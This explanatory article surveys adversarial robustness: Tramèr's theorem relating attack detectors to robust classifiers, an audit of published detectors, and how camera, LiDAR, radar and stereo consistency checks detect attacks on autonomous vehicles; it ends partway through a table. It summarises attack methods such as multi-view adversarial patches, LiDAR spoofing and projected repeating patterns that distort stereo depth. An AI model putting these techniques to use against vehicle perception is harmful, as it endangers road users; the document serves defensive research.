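Detection does have an advantage, as moving the natural input of class B from 10 to 5 shows. A detector that answers A up to 0.5 and B from 4.5 still withstands every change of up to 4. No classifier can do that, because an input at 2.5 could have come from either class. A classifier can withstand changes of up to 2, because the resulting ranges, −2 to 2 and 3 to 7, don't overlap.

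Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender repeats each bit five times, so 0 becomes 00000 and 1 becomes 11111. If noise flips one to four of the five bits, the receiver can tell that something is wrong, because the result is not a valid message. But the receiver can correct at most two flips, by choosing the closer valid message. Tramèr's classifier similarly searches for a nearby input that the detector accepts.

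### Turning a classifier into a detector

Conversely, a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 yields a detector whose robust risk with detection at ε is at most β. This detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of it.

Suppose the detector accepted an attack x̂ with a wrong label. The classifier would then give that wrong label to every input within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x̂ and the original input x. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust within that distance of x. The proof requires such a midpoint, which exists for the L∞ and L2 distances but not for every distance.

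The converse, turning a robust classifier into a detector, lowers accuracy on natural inputs. If a classifier labels 95% of natural inputs correctly but only 80% robustly, the detector rejects the 15% in between because they lie too close to a class boundary, so its accuracy on natural inputs is only 80%. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) found a similar trade-off for two-class problems, where more robustness means worse ordinary performance however the designer chooses which inputs to reject.

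Checking every nearby input is impractical here too, but a known limit on how quickly a network's output can change makes it unnecessary. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that rejects an input if the top class leads the runner-up by too little for the given budget. On a CIFAR-10 network with a known limit, the detector provably rejects every successful attack within the budget. Its false-alarm rate was 10.5% for an L2 budget of 0.1 and 95% for a budget of 1.0. Even the larger budget is below the value of about 1.7 that corresponds to eight grey levels.

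Most networks have no useful known limit, so Zhang and colleagues also built versions that estimate it for each input. As the converse suggests, making the classifier more robust improved one of these detectors. Adversarial training of the underlying classifier cut the detector's false-alarm rate from 93.6% to 32.2% at a budget of 0.5, while it still caught at least 99% of attacks.

### An audit of 14 detectors

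The theorem gives a quick way to check a detector's published results: compare its robust accuracy at ε with that of the best known classifier at ε/2. Tramèr did this for 14 detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he used the bound

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false-alarm rate − share of attacks missed − error rate on natural inputs

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. The table shows six of the 14.

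| Detector | Data | Budget ε | Detector's implied robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added outlier class | Digits | L∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Digits | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density with uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance, full version | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
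| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

One result was implausible even without the theorem. The detector in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* supposedly caught at least 95% of attacks on handwritten digits with an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace the picture with a real one from another class, which no detector could recognise as an attack.

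The audit is somewhat harsh, because Tramèr treated the papers' results as claims about all possible attacks, when most of the papers had tested only fixed ones. A useless detector can also pass the check. *The Odds are Odd* passed, even though an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

Recent adaptive tests give more believable figures. For the verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, the same bound gives a robust accuracy of about 31% on CIFAR-10 at eight grey levels, well below the 79% that a classifier had reached at four grey levels. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports the robust accuracy of classifier and detector together, as Tramèr recommends. Under the paper's own adaptive attack, its detector raised this accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08% for one adversarially trained classifier. The appropriate comparison for the 83.08% is the best classifier's accuracy at half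 the budget, not the 55.88%.

#### Could extra computation explain the results?

The theorem does not prove any of the 12 results wrong, since they could all be correct if heavy computation at test time made classifiers much more robust. Tramèr doubts that it would, because adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and falls short only on new ones, which suggests that classifiers lack data rather than computing power.

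Later evidence is mixed. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, 2025) cite a 2022 evaluation in which none of the tested defences that do extra computation on each input beat ordinary fixed ones. But they also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that such computation can help in principle. Their example is a specially constructed task of generating answers, so it is little evidence about image classifiers. It still shows that Tramèr's argument rests on experience with current methods and not on a general law.

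#### Certified defences

Certified defences allow a more reliable comparison, because a proof guarantees their robust accuracy and weak attacks cannot inflate it. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier from 2020 reached 39% for perturbations of up to four grey levels and 33% for up to eight. A certified detector from 2021 reached 37% for up to eight and 32% for up to sixteen. The detector therefore achieved about the same robust accuracy against perturbations twice as large, as the theorem predicts.

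The match could be partly a coincidence, since unlimited computation would make it easy to certify more inputs. Certified detectors have also improved since. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) got better results by giving the network several reject classes instead of one.

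### Is rejecting an altered input really free?

Under Tramèr's definition, rejecting an altered input never counts as an error, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that this can hide serious problems. A car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a human to take over, so an attacker could cause trouble just by triggering rejections.

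One detector they examined had a robust accuracy of 75.5% on handwritten digits against changes of up to 40% of the brightness range, and it rejected only 1.82% of natural digits. But for 99.3% of the test digits, some change of no more than 2% of the brightness range made it reject the digit.

Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is smaller than a chosen fraction α of the budget. For two-class problems, their theorem implies that a detector for budget ε then needs an underlying classifier that is robust at

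ε′ = (1 + α)ε / 2

With α = 0, ε′ is Tramèr's ε/2. If the system has to correctly classify inputs changed by up to a quarter of the budget, α is 0.25 and ε′ is 0.625ε. For a budget of eight grey levels, the classifier has to withstand changes of five levels instead of four. If the system may not reject any altered input, α is 1 and the advantage of detection disappears.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used the converse to build a better defence rather than to check old ones. Its system can reject inputs, and it can also adjust itself to the unlabelled, possibly altered test inputs before answering. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to eight grey levels, it reached a robust accuracy of 73.9%, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result. But the earlier classifier had to label every input, and the gain looks less impressive beside the 79% that classifiers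 reached with changes of up to four grey levels.

### Which attackers does the theorem cover?

The theorem concerns the worst possible attack within a fixed distance, so it doesn't count against a detector meant to catch careless attackers or attackers who don't know the detector exists.

The theorem also doesn't account for how hard an attack is to find. A detector might be secure in practice if successful attacks exist but nobody can compute them, which is how encryption protects messages. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) defines security in this way for a classifier that can abstain. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2020 construction that uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge. It resists attackers with limited computing power in a setting where no classifier could resist attackers with unlimited computing power. These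 constructions show that the theorem doesn't rule out such defences, but they don't show that ordinary image detectors are protected in this way.

The result is also specific to classification, where there are only a few possible answers. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* that for some generative tasks, where outputs are open-ended, identifying adversarial inputs is strictly harder than taking extra time to correct the output.

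Stickers and other patches don't fit the theorem well either. Researchers usually measure a patch by the size of the connected area it covers, and this measure breaks the triangle inequality. A small patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right are each within the limit, but no single small patch covers both corners. Counting changed pixels anywhere in the picture would satisfy the inequality but would also allow scattered changes that no sticker could make.

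### What the theorem implies for extra sensors

The theorem holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so the input can combine a camera picture with a LiDAR scan of the same scene. The combined distance could be the larger of the camera and LiDAR changes after each is divided by its own budget. A detector that withstands attacks using both full budgets then yields a classifier that withstands attacks using half of each.

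An attacker who can alter the picture but not the scan might hide a truck from the camera, but the scan would still show a large object 20 metres ahead. A detector can reject the input because the picture and the scan disagree. The classifier built from this detector would search for slightly different pictures that fit the same scan, and would find ones that show a truck.

A second sensor therefore helps by supplying information that the attacker cannot alter, which is as useful for classifying the scene as for detecting the attack. This is an inference from the theorem, and Tramèr does not state or test it. It also ignores how much computation each task takes, and comparing two lists of detected objects may be much easier than building a system that always identifies the truck. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can reach both sensors.

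The inference assumes that the defender knows which sensor to trust. If the attacker might have altered either one, distance should be measured by the number of altered sensors. Suppose each sensor could identify the object on its own. With two sensors, the defender can tell that one is wrong but not which one, because the number of altered sensors that can be corrected is only half the number that can be detected, and half of one rounds down to zero. With three, the defender can detect two altered sensors or correct one by majority vote, as with a bit repeated three times.

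Control engineers have found the same limit for systems that estimate a state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, from many sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) explains that, without noise, the state can be estimated exactly despite k attacked sensors only if any 2k sensors can be removed and the rest still determine the state. Correct estimation is therefore impossible in general once an attacker controls half the sensors, as *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) points out. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) argues that this limit is too strict under its narrower assumptions about which sensors the attacker may have altered.

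## How can extra cameras and sensors expose an attack?

An attack on one sensor usually leaves the others' data unchanged, so the data from different sensors should stop matching. If someone shines a laser into one camera, the other cameras still show the road as it is. Similarly, false echoes sent to a LiDAR sensor can make it detect an object that no camera shows. Checking sensors against one another is already a common strategy for securing automated vehicles, according to Duke University's *WARNING* (2022).

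Sensors measure different things from different positions, so a detector has to convert their data into a common form before comparing it. That form can be features from a neural network, depth, or positions in a picture, and each choice exposes some attacks and misses others.

### Comparing overlapping cameras

Two cameras on the same car both capture part of the road ahead. Comparing their pictures pixel by pixel doesn't work, because a nearby object appears in a different place in each. A detector can compare features instead:

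1. Run each picture through the same network, which turns it into a list of numbers describing its content.
2. Measure how well the lists match.
3. Raise an alarm if they match much worse than they do in natural driving.

Cosine similarity is a simple way to compare two lists. It is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. If the left camera's picture gives (3, 4) and the right camera's gives (4, 3), the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If an attack changes the right camera's list to (4, −3), the similarity falls to 0. A more flexible detector is a second network that learns which combinations of lists occur naturally.

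Comparing features from cameras with overlapping views can expose blur, glare or altered pixels in one camera's picture. The check can't detect anything outside the overlap, and it may miss a change that affects all the cameras alike. It may also miss a small object if it compares only a short list of features. An attacker who knows how the check works can try to alter one picture so that its features still match the other's, much as attackers evade feature-based detectors for single images.

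### Depth from two cameras

A stereo camera allows a more exact comparison, using the disparity, which is how many pixels a point shifts between the left and right pictures. The depth, or distance ahead, is

depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

The baseline is the distance between the two cameras, and the focal length is in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a baseline of 0.5 metres and a disparity of 20 pixels, the depth is 1,000 × 0.5 / 20 = 25 metres.

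If an attacker adds a ghost pedestrian to only the left picture, the stereo software looks for the same pedestrian in the right picture. It either finds nothing or matches the ghost with something else, which gives an implausible depth. To pass the check, the attacker would have to add the ghost to both pictures with the correct disparity.

Stereo cameras can also expose some false images in the scene itself. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier demonstration in which an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road made a Tesla brake. Both cameras of a stereo pair would capture the projection, but its depth would match the flat road, not an upright person. A life-size cardboard pedestrian would be harder to expose because it does stand upright at the measured distance.

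The depth measurement becomes less precise with distance. At 25 metres, an error of one pixel changes the estimate by little more than a metre. At 100 metres the disparity is only 5 pixels, and misreading it as 4 gives an estimate of 125 metres. A detector therefore has to tolerate large depth differences for distant objects, which makes attacks involving them harder to detect.

### Projecting LiDAR and radar onto the picture

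LiDAR measures distance directly, so a detector can check whether an object in the camera picture has laser echoes at a matching depth. It works as follows:

1. Convert the position of each echo from the LiDAR's coordinates to the camera's, using the known positions of both sensors.
2. Calculate where the echo belongs in the picture. An echo from 25 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right appears 1,000 × 2 / 25 = 80 pixels to the right of the centre.
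3. For each object that the camera pipeline detects, collect the echoes inside its outline and check their distance. A car 1.5 metres tall should appear 60 pixels tall at 25 metres.
4. Check the other direction too, by looking in the picture for every object that the LiDAR pipeline detects.

Radar adds a test of motion, because it measures how fast an object is approaching. If the car is 25 metres away and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, it will be 20 metres away after half a second, and its outline should have grown from 60 to 75 pixels. If the outline stays the same size, it doesn't match the radar data.

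A missing echo doesn't prove that an object is fake. LiDAR has trouble with dark and mirror-like surfaces, and wood is almost transparent to radar, as Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *AD²*. Errors in the sensors' alignment or timing can also put a real echo in the wrong part of the picture.

A single camera can't measure distance, which is another weak point. An outline 60 pixels tall could be a car 1.5 metres tall at 25 metres or a van 1.8 metres tall at 30 metres. So false echoes at a slightly wrong distance may still match a real vehicle in the picture. Duke University suggests that cars may need 3D vision, or data from nearby cars, to be fully protected.

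### Why a sticker passes these checks

| Check | Attacks it can expose | Attacks it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Features of overlapping cameras | Blur, glare or altered pixels in one camera | The same change in every camera, or a change outside the shared area |
| Stereo depth | A ghost in one picture, or an image projected onto the road | A real object with a misleading appearance |
| LiDAR echoes in the picture | An object that only one of the two sensors detects | False echoes at a slightly wrong distance |
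| Radar motion | An object whose apparent size changes at the wrong rate | An object that moves as expected but has the wrong label |

A sticker that makes the classifier misread a road sign passes all four checks. The sign is a real object, so stereo and LiDAR measure the same, correct depth, and its motion relative to the car is correct. Every camera also captures the sticker.

Two cameras mounted 2 metres apart view a sign 25 metres away from directions that differ by less than 5 degrees. That small difference might still lead them to label the sign differently, but a sticker designed to work from many angles will probably fool both. Detecting such a sticker requires a separate source of information about what the sign means, such as a map of speed limits.

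### A camera–LiDAR detector with measured error rates

In *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a detector that compares depth from two cameras with depth from LiDAR. A neural network estimates the disparity of every pixel from the two camera pictures. The detector then uses the stereo formula to convert each LiDAR distance into the disparity it should produce, and projects the result onto the same picture.

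The detector compares only pixels that have a LiDAR measurement. It counts a pixel as inconsistent if the two disparities differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the smaller disparity. If the share of inconsistent pixels exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

In the stereo example, the cameras give a disparity of 20 pixels, so a LiDAR disparity between 17 and 23 pixels would be close enough. This range corresponds to distances of about 22 to 29 metres. For an object at 100 metres, the same 3-pixel tolerance would accept any distance from about 63 to 250 metres.

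Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 sets of recordings from KITTI, a widely used collection of real driving data, and added the attacks by computer. The LiDAR attack created a false object 2.5 metres wide at a distance of 6 to 10 metres, which a LiDAR-based detector mistook for an obstacle in 986 of 1,000 cases. The camera attack added a large round spot of light, which cut a camera-based car detector's average precision from 84.6% to 61.5%.

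The table shows the consistency detector's average detection rate over every combination of attacked sensors. The false-alarm setting is the share of natural recordings that Zhang and colleagues allowed to exceed the threshold when they set it.

| False-alarm setting | LiDAR and two cameras | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.46% | 99.94% |
| 1% | 99.89% | 99.97% |
| 5% | 99.91% | 100% |

A simpler method compared the objects that the camera and LiDAR pipelines detected. It caught at most 65.3% of the attacks on the LiDAR and two cameras. Zhang and colleagues explain that this method often fails when an attack covers only part of an object or none at all, whereas the disparity check can use the whole image.

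The 0% setting puts the threshold at the highest value in the natural recordings used to set it, so the detector can still raise false alarms on new frames. Even if all 1,000 recordings had been used to set the threshold, and new frames were independent samples from the same conditions, about one new frame in 1,000 would exceed it on average. At 20 frames a second, that is about 72 false alarms an hour.

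Small attacks are a bigger problem. The detector caught over 90% of light spots covering 24% of the picture, but few of those covering 5% to 15%. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the smaller spots did little harm to object detection. But an adversarial patch can do much more harm than a random spot of light of the same size.

Natural recordings also often contain inconsistent pixels, up to about 20% in most cases. In the stereo example, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall would cover less than 1% of a KITTI-sized picture at 25 metres. An attack that hides only this car could therefore go unnoticed in a score for the whole picture. Checking each object separately would solve this, but it relies on the object detectors that the attacker may be trying to fool.

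### Working out which sensor is wrong

If LiDAR detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, either sensor may be under attack. But even without an attack, a camera can miss a dark object at night. The detector can report the disagreement, but the car still has to decide whether to brake.

Always trusting the LiDAR is unsafe. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that false objects placed 5 to 8 metres from a car consistently fooled all three LiDAR-only detectors when they contained 60 or more false points. Always trusting the camera is also unsafe, because an attacker could hide an obstacle with a sticker.

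#### What another sensor adds

A majority vote among three sensors works only if each can detect the obstacle on its own. The detector by Zhang and colleagues needs four sensors, because a camera needs a second camera to measure depth. A LiDAR and two cameras give only two depth maps to compare, and when the maps disagree, any of the three sensors could be responsible.

A third camera makes it possible to tell the attacks apart. Camera 3 serves as the reference, so the detector has one depth map from LiDAR, one from cameras 1 and 3, and one from cameras 2 and 3. Each attacked sensor produces its own pattern of disagreement:

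| Attacked sensor | LiDAR and camera 1 | LiDAR and camera 2 | Cameras 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | agree | agree | agree |
| LiDAR | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Camera 1 | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Camera 2 | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Camera 3 | disagree | disagree | disagree |

When one sensor was attacked at a time, this method identified it in 98.15% of cases at the 1% setting. At the 5% setting, the rate fell to 95.75%, because a false alarm in any one comparison can turn one pattern into another.

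Zhang and colleagues also prove that the method works with more attacked sensors, as long as at least three sensors are unaffected. With one LiDAR and nine cameras, it could identify seven attacked sensors. This seems to contradict the general limit for state estimation, since seven is more than half of the ten sensors.

The proof avoids that limit by assuming that every comparison involving an attacked sensor shows a disagreement. That assumption is plausible for separate spots of light, but not for an attacker who coordinates the false data. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), for instance, studies attacks that spoof a camera and a LiDAR together.

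A detector can also look for problems in each sensor's own data. If the camera picture is badly blurred and the radar data look normal, the camera is more likely to be at fault. In their study of camera–radar fusion, Zhou and colleagues recommend both estimating each sensor's reliability separately and checking the sensors against each other.

#### What the previous frame adds

Real objects don't usually appear suddenly at close range. At 20 frames a second, a car approaching at 30 metres per second moves only 1.5 metres between frames. If LiDAR suddenly detects a car 8 metres ahead on an open road, earlier frames should have shown it farther away. If neither the LiDAR nor the camera recorded it then, and the camera still doesn't, the LiDAR is probably wrong.

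According to *ADoPT* (2023), the method in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts how objects should move and compares the prediction with what the LiDAR pipeline detects next. *ADoPT* applies its own check over time to the raw laser points, so it doesn't depend on the type of object.

Earlier frames can mislead too. A real pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van can appear as suddenly as a false object. An attacker could also introduce a false object far away and move it closer at a realistic speed, which would make it consistent with earlier frames. If the attack began before the car arrived, the car has no clean earlier frames for comparison.

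#### PhyScout

PhyScout, the system by Xu and colleagues, uses one camera's earlier frames to check the conclusions drawn from all the sensors. It finds distinctive points in each frame, such as corners and edges, and uses successive frames to locate them in space. It then predicts where the points should appear in the next frame and measures the error.

If another sensor indicates an obstacle 10 metres ahead, PhyScout assigns that distance to the points inside the obstacle's outline. Points that actually belong to a distant kerb then won't move as predicted, and the error rises. If a previously detected car disappears from the list of obstacles but its points keep moving as expected, PhyScout treats the car as hidden by something. It handles a sudden change of label similarly, such as when a car is relabelled a "bird" but its points keep moving as before.

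Xu and colleagues also tried the system on a small indoor robot moving at 1 metre per second towards printed stop signs. In twenty trials, the system detected every attack on the sign detector and raised no false alarms. Even if each trial had included three unaltered signs, zero false alarms among 60 signs would only show that the false alarm rate is probably below about 5%.

PhyScout took 55 to 75 milliseconds to detect the attacks in simulation, whereas the driving software needed 208 milliseconds to turn false data into a control command. PhyScout uses the camera as its reference rather than treating all sensors equally. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a single point of failure, and they exclude fog, very dim light and large changes to the picture. The method for hidden objects relies on an earlier detection, so it may not help with a sign that the classifier never recognised.

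Unlike many designers of such systems, Xu and colleagues tried attacks aimed at the detector itself. In one traffic-light scene, they had to move more than 62% of the distinctive points to change the result. Patches optimised to increase the error also failed to reach the alarm threshold. But they only tried to raise the error, and someone creating a false obstacle would need to keep it low. These tests therefore don't show whether an informed attacker could get a false obstacle past the detector.

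### AD²: three cameras and two moments

AD², which Sahu and colleagues published in February 2026, compares images across cameras and over time. It monitors driving systems that go straight from sensor data to steering and braking. These systems may not produce a list of detected objects to check for consistency, so AD² uses only the camera images.

Sahu and colleagues tested three attacks in CARLA, a driving simulator:

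- **Poltergeist** is the sound attack on image stabilisers mentioned earlier, which the simulation reproduces as blur.
- **SNAL** ("Steal Now, Attack Later") makes small digital changes that cause an object detector to find ghost objects. The changes were limited to four or eight grey levels.
- **ESIA** (electromagnetic signal injection attack) interferes with the camera's electronics and produces coloured strips in the picture.

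Even intermittent attacks could affect driving. One system, Transfuser, completed the test route with a perfect driving score of 100. Its score fell to 0.13 when the Poltergeist attack blurred every frame, and to 36 with every eleventh frame blurred. A detector therefore has to catch intermittent attacks as well as continuous ones.

#### How AD² works

AD² receives pictures from the left, centre and right cameras, whose views overlap, at two successive moments. It processes the six pictures in four steps:

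1. A small image network turns each picture into a list of 64 numbers.
2. A spatial transformer compares the lists from the three cameras. A transformer is a network that can relate any item in its input to any other.
3. A temporal transformer compares the current frames with the previous ones.
4. A final layer labels the current frames as clean or as one of the three attacks.

Sahu and colleagues trained the network on 11,210 examples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. The test set contained 1,780 clean examples and 890 of each attack. In each example, neither, one or both of the moments were attacked, and the network had to label the second moment.

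#### Could an anomaly detector find the same attacks?

Sahu and colleagues also tried kernel PCA, which reconstructs an input from the main patterns in natural data. In a plot of the resulting features, the blurred pictures partly separated from the clean ones, but pictures from the other two attacks did not.

The classification results were also poor. One version of kernel PCA had an overall accuracy of 40%. It recognised all the blurred examples, but its error rates imply that it labelled all the SNAL examples and about 99% of the clean ones as ESIA. At least in the features this method used, the images altered by SNAL and ESIA were therefore not unusual enough for a detector to find them without learning what the attacks look like.

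#### What the perfect score means

AD² labelled every test example correctly. The best rival, CyberDet, was 98.1% accurate. It missed 1.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean examples, which would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second.

AD² is also smaller than CyberDet, with 1.1 million parameters instead of 23.5 million, so it takes up less memory. It is faster too, taking 0.16 milliseconds per example on a graphics processor instead of 0.26, but this difference matters little when a new frame arrives only every 50 milliseconds.

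AD² got its perfect score on the three kinds of attack it was trained on, and Sahu and colleagues did not test it on a fourth. A supervised classifier like AD² can miss most attacks of a new kind, as Grosse and colleagues' digit classifier did. The clean examples were ordinary simulator pictures. Vibration or a dirty lens can blur a real camera's pictures, and AD² might mistake that blur for a Poltergeist attack.

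The results also don't show that comparing cameras helped. The attacks affected all three cameras at once, and Sahu and colleagues did not test AD² without its spatial transformer. If every picture is blurred at both moments, the pictures may still be consistent across cameras and over time. AD² detected these cases too, so it probably relies at least partly on visible traces in individual pictures. A better test would be to attack one camera at a time and compare AD² with a version that examines each picture separately.

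The false-alarm rate is uncertain as well. The test produced no false alarms on 1,780 clean examples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3/1,780, or 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that would be about 120 false alarms an hour. The calculation also assumes the examples are independent, but they all came from one 1,130-metre route, where many scenes look alike. The test therefore can't show that false alarms are rare enough for a car to brake at every alarm.

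#### The missing informed attacker

Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about AD². They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which are hard to produce amid background noise and interference. This is reasonable for Poltergeist and ESIA, because an attacker who shakes a stabiliser with sound has little control over individual pixels.

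This is less convincing for SNAL, which changes the digital picture directly. An attacker with that access doesn't need to produce a precise physical signal. They could optimise the changes both to create ghost objects and to make AD² label the picture as clean, as informed attackers have done with most single-image detectors. Sahu and colleagues leave defences against such attacks to future work.

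## Do extra sensors stop attacks in tests?

Extra sensors could protect a car in two ways. Fusion might still give the right answer when one sensor is wrong, because the other sensors outweigh it. A consistency check might also detect that the sensors disagree and raise an alarm, even if the fused answer is wrong. A system can do well at one and badly at the other.

Suppose a truck is 20 metres ahead. An attack on the camera makes the truck seem 40 metres away, while the radar still measures 20. If the fusion software gives the camera 90% of the weight, the fused distance is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38 metres, almost as wrong as the camera's. But a check that compares the sensors before fusion finds a gap of 20 metres and can raise an alarm. If the attacker gets both sensors to show 40 metres, the fused distance is also 40 metres and the check finds no gap.

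Most published tests measure only how wrong the fused output becomes. Readers usually have to look at which sensors the attack changed and infer whether comparing the sensors would have caught it.

### Several cameras facing one patch

Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, tested whether one flat patch can fool three cameras at once. They placed three webcams in a row, 70 centimetres apart, to imitate a car's front cameras, and showed the patches on a screen 1 to 2 metres away. Each camera had its own copy of an object detector. A patch counted as fooling a camera if its detector mistook the patch for a chosen object, such as a car or a stop sign, with more than 50% confidence.

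Patches from an older method, designed for a single camera, fooled at least one of the three cameras in 51% of attempts. A new method that optimised patches for several viewpoints raised this to 71%. It also produced 11% more patches that fooled all three. Extra cameras therefore gave some protection, but an attacker who planned for them could reduce it.

The older patches depended heavily on the viewing angle. Those meant to look like a person fooled all three cameras in 48% of attempts when they faced the cameras directly, but in only 3% on a simulated billboard at random angles. For patches meant to look like a car, the rate fell from 37% to 7%. The new method did better than the older one on billboards and signs, but on a T-shirt, a shape its training had not included, it did worse for two of the four target objects.

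Two neighbouring webcams viewed a screen 1 metre away from directions about 35 degrees apart. That angle is far larger than for the distant road sign in the earlier example, so the laboratory set-up may have made the extra cameras look more protective than they would be on a car. However, the patches were weakest at the greatest distance, presumably because the cameras captured less detail.

The three detectors ran separately, and nobody compared their outputs. A consistency check could catch a patch that fools only one or two cameras, because the outputs would disagree, but it would miss a patch that fools all three in the same way. Optimising for several viewpoints made patches that fool all three in the same way more common.

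### Two cameras that measure depth

A stereo camera has to find the same point in both pictures, and repeating patterns make this difficult because several matches can look equally good. With the stereo camera from the earlier example, a fence 25 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. If its slats repeat every 5 pixels, disparities of 15 and 25 pixels fit almost as well, which would put the fence at 33 or 20 metres.

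Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can exploit this weakness with simple repeating patterns, without machine learning. They tested two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was.

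In a driving test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used automated-driving system. The University of Florida's article about the study, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), explains that the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. In the CARLA simulator, the attack also worked at speeds of up to 40 kilometres an hour.

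Both cameras show the pattern accurately, and the error comes from how the software matches the two pictures, so comparing them for signs of tampering wouldn't help. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective. They propose using similarity scores, which measure how well possible matches fit, to detect and suppress wrong depths. For conventional algorithms, according to the University of Florida, the software recognises a repeated pattern and avoids choosing the wrong match. For neural networks, the researchers changed the models.

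Such a method could also prevent accidents that involve no attacker, since ordinary fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error.

Not every repeating pattern has this effect. In one *DepthVanish* (2025) test, a patch with a simple repeated pattern left the estimated depth at 7.1 metres, when the true distance was 7 metres. Both studies' results can be right if the effect depends on the pattern and the system that reads it.

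Retraining the network on known patterns gives only partial protection. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) measured the share of pixels with a clearly wrong disparity. Retraining cut this share from over 70% to below 10% for patterns found before retraining. But when the researchers searched again using the retrained networks, they found new patterns that still caused noticeable errors. Single-image detectors trained on a fixed set of attacks have the same problem.

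An attack on only one of the two cameras can also corrupt the depth estimate. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched glass cover over one camera of an Intel RealSense stereo pair and a clean one over the other. The estimate for a marked area showed a false surface much closer to the camera. When both covers were clean, the same camera and scene gave a stable depth close to the measured distance.

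Here the second camera did not make the fused output robust, even though its picture was clean. A check that compared the two pictures for blur or glare might have detected the difference, but it couldn't have distinguished a deliberate scratch from ordinary wear.

### Early tests of a camera with LiDAR

LiDAR measures distance without matching images, so it should complement a camera better than a second camera would. Four studies from 2020 and 2021 tested this, and their results appear to conflict.

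Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, reached the most favourable conclusion. They built similar object detectors that used only the camera, only LiDAR, or both, and attacked one sensor at a time. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer mistakes. On unaltered data, the best fused detector scored 0.361, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone. The fused detectors were also usually more robust under attack. Their advantage over a camera-only detector was largest when the attack changed the whole picture and the network merged the camera and LiDAR data at the start.

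Adversarial training, which usually helps image classifiers, often made the fused detectors worse. Training on attacked pictures could reduce robustness to attacks on pictures and also reduced robustness to attacks on LiDAR. In one case, precision on unaltered data fell from 0.361 to 0.200. Training on attacks against both sensors at once avoided some of these problems but improved robustness only slightly.

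#### Adding a camera gives the attacker another way in

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated an object on a car's roof that was meant to hide the car from other vehicles. The object appeared consistently in the camera images and the LiDAR data. They optimised it against the detector's LiDAR input, its camera input or both. The table shows the share of previously detected cars that the detector then missed, on the public KITTI recordings and on a larger collection, XENITH.

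| Detector | Input the object was optimised against | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.85% | 23.80% |
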